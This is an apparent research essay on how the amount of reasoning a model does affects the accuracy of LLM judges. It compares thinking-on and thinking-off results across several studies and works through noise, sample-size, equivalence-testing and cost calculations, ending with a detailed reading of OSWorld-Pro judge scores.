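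Models can do very different amounts of reasoning when thinking is switched on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with thinking on and off. With it on, Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639, about 80 times as many. If Claude's verdicts changed less than Qwen's in such a test, this could be because Claude had hardly thought.

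An open-weight judge's accuracy can also depend on which company hosts the model, because hosts may run the same weights with different software or numerical precision. Grayzel let OpenRouter choose the host for each call. Over four runs at the highest setting, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.829 and 0.875. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose calls went to ten hosts, and 1.1 points for Gemma-4-31B, which used one host for about 93 percent of its calls. With only three judges, Grayzel couldn't separate the effect of the host from ordinary randomness. This variation is too small to explain a 12-point gain, but it could produce or hide a 2-point gain.

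### Where the comparison starts

Two judges with identical scaling curves can seem to respond differently to more thinking if an experiment tests them over different ranges of thinking tokens. Suppose both are right 72 percent of the time with 100 tokens and 84 percent with 2,400 or more. An experiment that tests one judge at 100 and 2,400 tokens and the other at 2,400 and 10,400 will find a 12-point gain for the first and none for the second.

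Grayzel's results may differ between the two judges because they started at different points on similar curves of accuracy against compute. Gemini's default of about 2,400 tokens may already have been on the flat part, while gpt-oss-120b at minimal effort may have been near the bottom. Testing Gemini at a lower setting, and gpt-oss-120b at intermediate settings with its token counts recorded, would show whether the judges really differ.

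Accuracy may also fall before it rises as a judge reasons more. In *OSWorld-Pro*, judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, so a comparison that starts at "low" can show a larger gain than one that starts with no reasoning.

### The same model with thinking on and off

The on/off comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which thinking helped mainly with mathematics and coding, avoids the differences in size and general ability that complicate Grayzel's. Their results for three sizes of Qwen3, on pairs from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, help separate a judge's starting accuracy from its ability to use thinking:

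| Size | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed | Tokens used, on/off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 28% | 19.1 |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 25% | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 32% | 6.4 |

The smallest model gained the most points, but it also had the most errors to correct. Thinking removed between a quarter and a third of the errors at every size. If the same proportion held, a judge that was already right 96 percent of the time would gain only about 1 point.

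Two of their examples suggest why the benefit of thinking depends on the subject. In one, the responses disagree about a calculation in which 49 should count as two factors of 7. Without thinking, the judge preferred the response with more detailed explanations, even though that response miscounted. With thinking, it calculated ⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8 and picked the correct response. The judge already had all the information it needed to check the result and only had to do the arithmetic.

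The other example is a medical multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge picked the right response without thinking. With thinking, it settled on a wrong option about a 128-hertz tuning fork and chose the response that agreed. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. A judge that lacks a fact may also be unable to work it out, however long it thinks, so the extra reasoning gives it more chances to make a mistake.

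These harmful cases are partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, or router, to decide from the text of each item whether the judge should think. They also tested it on two judges based on Llama-3.1-8B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length. Always using the direct judge gave 67.3 percent accuracy, and always using the reasoning judge gave 79.9 percent at 4.1 times the cost. The router reached 80.9 percent at 2.9 times the cost. Leaving the choice to the Qwen3 judges themselves didn't work, because they answered yes more than 99 percent of the time when asked whether they needed to reason about an item.

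Switching modes in one model still leaves several things uncontrolled:

- **The prompt:** both modes had to explain their choice before the verdict, but the prompt asked for a "short explanation" only when thinking was off. The comparison is therefore between a little reasoning and a lot, with slightly different instructions.
- **The model's training:** reasoning models usually learn to reason on problems with checkable answers. The gains in mathematics and coding may show where these models have learned to think well, and a model with different training might also gain on safety.
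- **The length of thinking:** switching it on multiplied the tokens by 19.1 for the smallest model but by only about 6 for the other two.

*Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern when models judged responses that involve images. Models with 8 billion parameters improved consistently with thinking on, while larger models gained little. Gains were larger on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended requests. The paper tested two model families. InternVL3.5 uses the same weights with thinking on or off, but Qwen3-VL has a separately trained version for each mode, so the Qwen3-VL results also include the effect of that training.

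### Thinking compared with other uses of compute

Thinking gives a judge more text to work with, but an experimenter can also supply text in other ways. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared thinking with such alternatives on RewardBench, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With thinking off, they tried adding labeled examples, a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tried combining several verdicts. They presented each pair of responses in both orders.

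The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. The average gives the four categories equal weight, and compute is relative to the plain judge with thinking off:

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
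| Seven labeled examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Jayarao and colleagues emphasize that thinking gained more than twice as many points as seven examples did, with less than a quarter of the compute. The examples use a lot of compute because the judge has to read all seven before every verdict. Giving the judge a reference answer gained 6.2 points for 0.4 units of extra compute, which is similar per unit to thinking's gain of 10.5 points for 0.8 units. However, the compute figure for the reference answer leaves out the work of writing it.

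The low cost of thinking in this table also depends on the unit. Jayarao and colleagues estimated arithmetic operations from the number of input tokens L and output tokens T. For a model with N layers, width d and an expansion ratio r in its feed-forward layers, the estimates are

reading = N[(4 + 2r)Ld² + 2dL²]

writing = N[(4 + 2r)Td² + 2d(LT + T(T − 1)/2)]

The d² terms cover the work on each token, and the other terms cover attention to the rest of the text. With thinking off, most of the compute went to reading, because the items are long and the verdicts short. Thinking multiplied the compute for writing by 3.6 to 7.3, depending on the category, but total compute by only 1.5 to 2.5. Zhang and colleagues counted generated tokens and found a ratio of 6.3 for the same model. The two studies therefore agree much better on how much compute thinking adds than one would expect from comparing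 1.8 times with 6.3 times.

The absolute estimates of reading compute are the same for all three models, although N and d differ between them, so at least two of the estimates must be wrong. The ratios within a single model are less affected because the same factors appear in both formulas.

The rubric's lead on safety is also less impressive than it looks. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests contains the words "the correct behavior is to refuse". A judge given this rubric is therefore told which kind of response the label favors. The plain judge, with thinking on or off, has to determine whether the request is dangerous without that information.

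None of these conditions combines thinking with a reference, a rubric or examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a judge gains from thinking when it already has a reference solution, as Grayzel's judges did. The gains from thinking and from a reference may partly overlap, since a judge without a reference might use its thinking tokens to work out the answer. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge with less work, and notes that cheap judges trailed expensive ones by about 10 percent in an earlier study without references.

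The studies also used different sampling settings. Jayarao and colleagues used the settings recommended for each mode, which made word choice slightly more random in some respects with thinking off. This gave each mode a fair chance, but it meant that the sampling settings changed along with the thinking. Zhang and colleagues avoided that by using a temperature of 0.6 for both modes, though the same settings may suit one mode better than the other.

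Jayarao and colleagues found almost the same average gain at all three sizes, but it came from different categories:

| Size | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +18.8 | +10.1 |
| 1.7 billion | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 | +21.1 | +10.3 |
| 4 billion | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 | +10.5 |

Thinking helped most on items that were too hard for a judge to get right quickly but not beyond its ability. The smallest model improved most on ordinary chat, where the largest was already right 95 percent of the time. On Chat Hard, the smallest model stayed below 50 percent accuracy even with thinking, while the largest gained almost 19 points.

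Thinking corrected far more of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on Reasoning items than on Chat. The model was right only with thinking on for 16.6 percent of Reasoning items, and right only with thinking off for 1.7 percent. On Chat, the figures were 2.7 and 1.8 percent, nearly as balanced as Gemini's five corrections and five new errors on proofs.

### A judge trained to answer without thinking

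A model with thinking switched off may never have learned to judge well without it. DirectJudge, Guo and colleagues' baseline in *Reward Reasoning Model*, did learn this, which gives thinking a stronger opponent. The full results by category show where each kind of judge does better:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge, 7 billion | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
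| Reasoning judge, 7 billion | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| DirectJudge, 32 billion | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| Reasoning judge, 32 billion | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 7.4 points better on Reasoning but 4 points worse on Chat Hard. Jayarao and colleagues, however, found that thinking raised their largest model's accuracy on Chat Hard by 18.7 points. Their model had scored 60.1 percent with thinking off, compared with 85.1 percent for the larger DirectJudge. Size accounts for some of that difference, but DirectJudge had also learned from many labeled pairs. That training may have taught it to recognize, without written reasoning, flaws that an untrained judge finds only by thinking.

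An on/off comparison helps an operator decide whether to switch thinking on in a model they already have. The comparison with DirectJudge is more relevant to a developer choosing which kind of judge to train. The gain from thinking can be large in the first comparison and small in the second.

Guo and colleagues used the same data and base model for both judges, but the two judges still ended up with different weights. The reasoning judges also used more training compute per pair, because they generated long deliberations throughout training. The base models had already learned to reason at length from R1's output, which may have put DirectJudge at a disadvantage.

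Training also changes how a judge uses its thinking tokens. Guo and colleagues counted keywords in the thinking of the 32-billion-parameter judge and its base model. Signs of rechecking appeared in 63.3 percent of the trained judge's outputs, up from 52.8 percent of the base model's, while signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 16.9 to 8.4 percent. Keywords are a crude measure, and the counts don't show that these habits improved accuracy. But if a trained judge uses more of its thinking to compare responses, its scaling curve can be steeper than the base model's even when both write the same number of tokens.

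### How the mix of domains changes the slope

The overall scores in *Reward Reasoning Model* give each of RewardBench's four categories equal weight. Reasoning contains almost half of the items, so weighting by items gives a different result. The table applies three mixes to the same scores for the 32-billion-parameter judges. The third is an invented benchmark made up mostly of chat:

| Chat / Chat Hard / Safety / Reasoning | DirectJudge | Reasoning judge | Difference |
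|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 percent | 90.4% | 91.2% | +0.8 |
| 12 / 15 / 25 / 48 percent (by items) | 90.3% | 93.4% | +3.1 |
| 40 / 40 / 10 / 10 percent | 90.5% | 89.2% | −1.3 |

Neither judge changes between the three mixes, and DirectJudge scores about the same under all of them. But the apparent value of reasoning nearly quadruples in the second mix and becomes negative in the third.

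Benchmarks differ in how much mathematics and coding they contain. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two subjects make up 48 percent of RewardBench and 26 percent of JudgeBench, while RewardBench 2 is 10 percent mathematics and has no coding category. If extra thinking raised a judge's accuracy by 10 points in mathematics and coding and had no effect elsewhere, the judge would gain 4.8 points on RewardBench, 2.6 on JudgeBench and 1.0 on RewardBench 2.

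The mix also affects the horizontal axis, because judges think longer about some domains than others. If w is a domain's share of the items, ΔA its gain in accuracy and ΔT its extra compute per item, the slope for the whole benchmark is

slope = Σ wΔA / Σ wΔT

For Jayarao and colleagues' largest model, thinking took about 2.8 times as much extra compute on a Reasoning item as on a Chat item. It raised accuracy by 19.0 points on Reasoning and 1.0 point on Chat. If the extra compute for a Chat item is one unit, the slope would be 2.4 points per unit on a benchmark with 90 percent Chat items and 10 percent Reasoning items. With the proportions reversed, it would be 6.6. If a study plots each domain separately, readers can work out the slope for the mix of items they expect to give their own judge.

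## How many items and repeated runs does it take to see a slope?

In Grayzel's experiment, Gemini agreed with the experts on 84 percent of 200 proofs at both effort settings. But with only 200 proofs, the experiment could have missed a real gain or loss of a few percentage points. The smallest gain an experiment can detect depends on the number of items, the number of runs, and how often verdicts change between compute budgets.

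### Four sources of noise

| Source | Do more items reduce it? | Do more runs reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which items the benchmark happens to contain | Yes | No | Judging the same items at every budget |
| Randomness in the judge's sampling | Yes | Yes | – |
| Changes at the provider | No | No | Running all budgets in the same period, in mixed order |
| Errors in the labels | Partly | No | More raters per item, or corrected labels |

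More items average out the luck of which labels are wrong, but they don't raise the ceiling that wrong labels impose.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the first two sources. With n independent items and K runs on each,

variance of measured accuracy = (V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance between items in the judge's chance of being right, and V_runs is the average variance between runs on the same item. If those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per item cut the variance of the measured accuracy by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds.

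Changes at the provider are harder to deal with. If an experimenter runs low effort one week and high effort the next, and the provider updates the model in between, the update will look like an effect of thinking. Using a model alias such as "latest" can hide the change. Rao and Callison-Burch used such an alias for Jev and didn't record the version in their main runs, although all 2,250 requests in a stability test that day went to the same version.

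Caching can hide noise by making judges seem almost perfectly consistent. When Anand (2026) first repeated a set of judgments in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical because the software had returned stored responses.

### How much verdicts vary between runs

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on the same stored answers. The judges compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The model version stayed constant, and the temperature was zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts:

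| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most comparisons were stable. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only 12.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons.

Verdicts change more often when the answers are close in quality. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2 percent of outcomes changed on an identical rerun for one closely matched pair of models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority, but the order of the answers varied, so part of this may come from the judges favoring whichever answer came first.

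Newer judges still vary between runs. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched each model's own majority verdict 96.5 to 98.9 percent of the time.

Because the rates vary so much, experimenters need to measure the rate for their own judge and items, but few seem to. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, at most a fifth stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

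### The error on one accuracy and on a difference

For a judge with accuracy a on n independent items, the standard error is

SE(a) = √( a(1 − a) / n )

At 84 percent accuracy on 200 proofs, the standard error is 2.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±5 points. If the two budgets had used separate sets of 200 proofs, the interval on the difference in accuracy would be about ±7 points.

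Judging the same items at both budgets gives a much narrower interval, because an item that is hard at one budget is usually hard at the other. Items on which the judge is right both times, or wrong both times, cancel out. Let f be the share of items on which the verdict flips between right and wrong, and d the difference in accuracy. Then

SE(d) = √( (f − d²) / n )

Ten of Gemini's verdicts flipped, five in each direction, so f is 0.05 and d is zero. The standard error is 1.6 points, which gives an interval of about ±3 points. High effort could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by up to about 3 points.

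*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that counts only the flips. If the budget makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way. With ten flips, at least nine must go the same way for a two-sided test to reach 5 percent significance. On 200 items, a nine-to-one split changes accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The number of items needed to detect a gain δ is approximately

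n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · f / δ²

The first number sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a judge whose accuracy hasn't changed will appear to have changed in 5 percent of experiments. The second sets the power at 80 percent, so the experiment will detect a true gain of δ four times out of five.

| Verdicts that flip | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 items | 980 items | 440 items |
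| 10% | 7,800 items | 2,000 items | 870 items |
| 20% | 15,700 items | 3,900 items | 1,700 items |

Most judge benchmarks have fewer items than the first column requires. If 5 percent of items flip, the smallest gain an experiment can reliably detect with all 2,985 RewardBench items is about 1.1 points. With 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 10 percent flipping, it is 4.7 points.

### More items or more runs?

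Some verdicts that flip between budgets would also have flipped in a rerun at the same budget. Let f₀ be the share that flip between two runs at one budget, averaged over the two budgets. If the experimenter runs each budget K times and averages the results, f₀/K replaces f₀, and the f in the sample-size formula becomes

(f − f₀) + f₀ / K

Suppose 5 percent of verdicts flip between budgets and 4 percent flip between reruns. Detecting a 1-point gain then takes:

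| Runs at each budget | Items | Judge calls at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

With a fixed number of calls, judging new items is better than repeating runs, because new items reduce both kinds of noise. Repeated runs make sense when labeled items are scarce, as with expert-graded proofs. They help most when f₀ is close to f, as it was for Luna, whose verdicts changed about as often in a rerun as at high effort. The experimenter should average the accuracies of the runs, since taking a majority vote would be a different judging procedure.

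Two studies seem to disagree about whether the choice of items or randomness in the models' outputs adds more noise. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the answers and averaging over many runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Ayyagari found that the choice of prompts accounted for most of the uncertainty about neighboring ranks on a leaderboard, while the judge's randomness accounted for little.

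Wang's models wrote new answers in each run, whereas Ayyagari stored the answers and reran only the judge. Ayyagari's leaderboards compare different models, whose relative strengths vary from prompt to prompt. The difference between one judge's results at two compute budgets should vary less across prompts, so repeated runs may help more with a scaling curve than with a leaderboard.

More items or runs cannot show that a slope found for one judge holds for others. Anand found a similar limit when judges score systems from 0 to 5. Because judges disagree about which systems are better, the reliability of a single judge's scores on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, never reached the conventional threshold of 0.8, however many items the judge scored.

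### Items that share a prompt

The formulas above assume that items are independent. Many judge benchmarks break this assumption by using several responses to one prompt, or several criteria for one response. If a judge misunderstands the prompt, it may get all of these items wrong.

With m items per prompt and a correlation of ρ between results on the same prompt, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent items. *PanCanBench* checked its judge on 424 criteria from 40 questions, or 10.6 per question. If ρ were 0.2, the variance would nearly triple, and the 424 criteria would be as informative as 145 independent ones. One of Miller's real examples is a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

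The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. The software draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's items and budgets together, and recalculates the slope. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the slopes gives the confidence interval. Drawing items separately would make the interval too narrow. Grayzel's 200 proofs come from at most 30 problems, so even the ±3 points calculated above may be too narrow.

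Comparing a judge with itself is a good way to check the calculation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If far more than 5 percent of such comparisons are significant, the standard errors are too small. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small.

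### The best of many settings

The highest point on a curve usually overstates the judge's accuracy at that setting, because random error helped make it the highest. Suppose a judge is equally accurate at every setting, and 5 percent of its verdicts on 200 items change between reruns. The judge's randomness then gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. On average, the best of 10 settings will score 1.7 points above the true accuracy, and the best of 32 will score 2.3 points above it. Choosing the setting on one set of items and reporting its accuracy on another removes this bias.

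Testing every pair of budgets creates a similar problem, since ten budgets make 45 pairs and some will differ by chance. A single test of the slope avoids it. Let xᵦ be the logarithm to base 2 of budget b, x̄ the average of these, and yᵢᵦ equal to 1 if the verdict on item i is right at that budget and 0 if it is wrong. The slope for item i is

sᵢ = Σ (xᵦ − x̄) yᵢᵦ / Σ (xᵦ − x̄)²

The mean of sᵢ over all items is the gain in accuracy per doubling of the budget. Its standard error is the standard deviation of sᵢ divided by √n, or the clustered equivalent.

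Intermediate budgets add little precision to this estimate. Testing the same judge at five budgets, each double the last, gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the total rise, compared with 1.6 points when using only the lowest and highest budgets. Intermediate budgets are mainly useful for showing the curve's shape, since a curve that rises and then falls can have an average slope of zero.

### When a flat result shows that nothing changed

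A difference that isn't statistically significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. To show that two compute budgets give equivalent accuracy, the experimenter has to state a margin in advance, such as ±1 point, and show that the difference lies within it. The standard method, two one-sided tests, requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to fall inside the margin.

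Gemini's 90% interval on the proofs is ±2.6 points. That is too wide to establish equivalence within 2 points, but it would establish equivalence within 3 if Grayzel had chosen that margin beforehand and the proofs were independent. Luna's result on the nine rubric panels is stronger, because its 95% interval for the effect of high effort, −0.9 to +0.8 points, fits inside a margin of 1 point.

The margin has to be set before seeing the data, because anyone can find one that fits afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins calculated afterwards "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects, but they don't show that the effects still possible are too small to matter.

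Equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a gain of the same size. If the true difference is zero, 80 percent power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · f / m²

where m is the margin. With 5 percent flips, that is about 4,300 items for ±1 point and 1,070 for ±2.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. This gives a power of only about 60 percent, because the interval can cross the margin on either side. For two compressed versions of one model, with 17.7 percent flips and a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates 2,730 items, but the correct figure is about 3,780. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had stated a numerical margin in advance.

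### Counting flips in both directions

Singh's two compressed models differed by 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems, but between them 9.1 percent of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Similar changes can offset each other between neighboring budgets on a scaling curve, so experimenters should report both counts for each neighboring pair.

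Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, do this for models that solve problems, not for judges. They used budget forcing to make two 32-billion-parameter models think for 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500, on 60 competition mathematics problems. The table gives their results for the model based on DeepSeek-R1. They describe each count as the total number of flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens:

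| Budget | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | 46.5% |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | 50.2% |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | 54.9% |

The paper's counts of helpful and harmful flips don't match its accuracies. It treats 7,000 tokens as the point where more thinking starts to hurt, because harmful flips outnumber helpful ones from there onward. Between any two budgets, helpful flips minus harmful flips must equal the change in the number of correct answers. From 8,000 tokens onward, the counts imply a net loss of 18 answers out of 60, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The number of remaining flips should also shrink as the budget grows, but the harmful ones increase.

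The accuracies are good evidence of a large early gain but weak evidence of a later decline. With 60 problems, each problem is worth 1.7 points, so the 0.9-point drop after 12,000 tokens is about half of one problem. The paper's 95% interval for the drop, 0.4 to 1.4 points, is implausibly narrow for so few problems. The peak is also the best of 32 budgets, so some decline after it would be likely by chance.

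### Where repeated queries help most

Repeating every judgment the same number of times wastes queries on items that always get the same score from the judge. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving more queries to items whose scores vary more. Each new query goes to the item with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the item's scores and n is the number of queries it has had. The number of queries per item ends up proportional to σ².

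The variances are unknown at the start, so the method first queries every item equally often to estimate them. It then uses a cautiously high estimate of each variance, so that an item whose first few scores happen to agree still gets enough queries.

Saha and colleagues tested this by simulation on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2. Two small judges had scored each response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew from these stored scores. They report that their method needs about half as many queries as equal allocation to reach the same largest error in any item's average score. That holds in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, their method's error with 50,000 queries was 6 to 22 percent higher than that of equal allocation with 100,000. They also tuned the length of the first stage on the same experiments, and a poor choice removed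 most of the benefit.

The method minimizes the worst error on any item, whereas a scaling curve plots an average over items. For an average, queries should be proportional to the standard deviation σ, not to the variance. Suppose an experimenter has 20 queries for two items, whose scores have standard deviations of 1 and 3:

| Allocation | Queries | Largest standard error on an item | Standard error of the average |
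|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 and 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to variance | 2 and 18 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 5 and 15 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

Dividing repeats among items in proportion to their variance gives the average exactly the same precision as dividing them equally, whatever the variances are. An experimenter who wants a more precise curve should instead divide them in proportion to the standard deviation, σ. For right-or-wrong verdicts, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right on that item, so items with evenly split verdicts get the most repeats. Each item must still count equally in the final average, or the uncertain items will pull the estimated accuracy toward 50 percent.

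## How far do these choices change the reading of one experiment?

In *OSWorld-Pro*, three OpenAI models judged the same recordings of computer-using agents at six effort settings, from "none" to "max". The main score of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose by 7.2 points with more thinking, but one of the four labels behind that score accounts for more than nine tenths of the rise. Some judges in the same table stayed level or got worse as their effort increased.

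### The task and its scores

The recordings show agents working on 305 tasks on Linux computers. A task has 9.2 subgoals on average, which the agent must complete in order, and a recording has 55 steps on average. Each step consists of a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, such as a click. Human annotators gave every step four labels, and the judges had to reproduce them:

- Target: which subgoal is the agent working on?
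- Feasible: is it possible to complete that subgoal in this environment?
- Progress: did the step bring the subgoal closer?
- Complete: did the step complete it?

In an example from the annotators' guidelines, an agent has to add a slide to a presentation, change its title and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks "New Slide", the target is the subgoal of creating a slide. If the click creates the slide, progress and complete are both "yes".

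The team scored the judges at the step, subgoal and task levels. The step score is the mean of four macro-F1 scores, one per label. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The subgoal score is the share of subgoals for which the judge correctly decides whether the agent ever completed them. The task score is 100 minus the average gap between the percentage of subgoals completed according to the judge and the percentage according to the annotators. Errors can cancel in the task score, because a judge that misses one completed subgoal and wrongly credits another in the same task has a gap of zero for that task.

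These are Sol's results, with those of human reviewers who labeled the recordings independently:

| Effort | Step score | Subgoal score | Task score | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Low | 78.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 |
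| High | 81.5 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 93.3 |
| Xhigh | 82.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 97.2 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 93.8 |
| Max | 82.0 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| Human reviewers | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |

### Sol's curve on four axes

| Effort | Step score | Output tokens per task | All tokens per task | Cost of 305 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 2,069 | 146,635 | $188.99 |
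| Low | 78.4 | 2,706 | 147,272 | $192.88 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 3,631 | 148,197 | $198.52 |
| High | 81.5 | 4,900 | 149,466 | $206.26 |
| Xhigh | 82.0 | 7,072 | 151,638 | $219.51 |
| Max | 82.0 | 12,004 | 156,570 | $249.60 |

If the horizontal axis shows the six effort settings at equal intervals, the curve climbs quickly and levels off at the end. If it shows output tokens instead, the plateau looks much longer, because the step from xhigh to max takes up half the range and adds nothing to the score.

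Output tokens grew 5.8-fold from none to max, so Sol gained an average of 2.8 points per doubling. That average describes the curve poorly because the gain per doubling was 9.3 points between none and low, 3.2 between medium and high, and 0.9 between high and xhigh.

The judge reads about 145,000 tokens per task at every effort level, so total tokens rose by only 7 percent. On an axis of total tokens that starts at zero, the six points would form a nearly vertical line at the right edge. Cost rose by 32 percent. The team used Sol at max to score agents in the rest of the benchmark, although xhigh had the same step and task scores and cost $30 less.

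Thinking tokens would be a more informative axis, but the paper doesn't report them separately. With no reasoning, Sol wrote about 38 tokens per step, roughly the length of one step's verdict in the required format. If its verdicts were equally long at every setting, Sol used about 640 thinking tokens per task at low effort and 9,900 at max. It gained 3.6 points over that 16-fold increase, or 0.9 points per doubling of thinking tokens. Over the same range, it gained 1.7 points per doubling of output tokens.

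The token counts may be unreliable. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's interface was overstating output tokens for these models, and that the error grew with the length of the thinking. OpenAI's staff asked for details but didn't confirm a fault in the thread. The paper doesn't specify when the team ran the judges or how it counted tokens. If the same error affected its figures, the users' fitted formula would reduce Sol's thinking at max from 9,900 tokens to about a quarter of that.

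The cost axis depends on the price list. The paper's costs match the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which lists Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input. If the recordings were already cached, going from none to max would triple the cost of judging them instead of raising it by 32 percent.

The team also applied the short-prompt rate throughout. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, input costs twice as much and output costs 1.5 times as much when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens. At the average of about 2,600 input tokens per step, a recording would exceed that threshold after about 104 steps, and the longest recording has 149.

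### The label behind the rise

Sol's score for completion rose by 26.5 points from none to max. Completion is one of the four labels averaged in the step score, so it accounts for 6.6 points of the step score's 7.2-point rise. The average of the other three labels rose only from 77.2 to 77.9.

Most of the gain in completion, 19 points, came between none and low effort. Sol's completion score without reasoning was unusually low at 67.8, compared with 82.8 for Terra and 81.2 for Luna, the two cheaper models. If Sol had matched Terra's score without reasoning, its step score would have risen by 3.4 points instead of 7.2, and low effort would have been no better than none.

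Sol may have lost some completion points because the judges' prompt omits a rule from the annotators' guidelines, which said to mark a subgoal complete only on the step that first achieves it. A judge that keeps answering "yes" on later steps would lose points for completion. But these repeated answers don't affect the subgoal score, and Sol's also rose, from 83.8 to 94.1, so Sol must also have become better at recognizing which subgoals the agent had completed.

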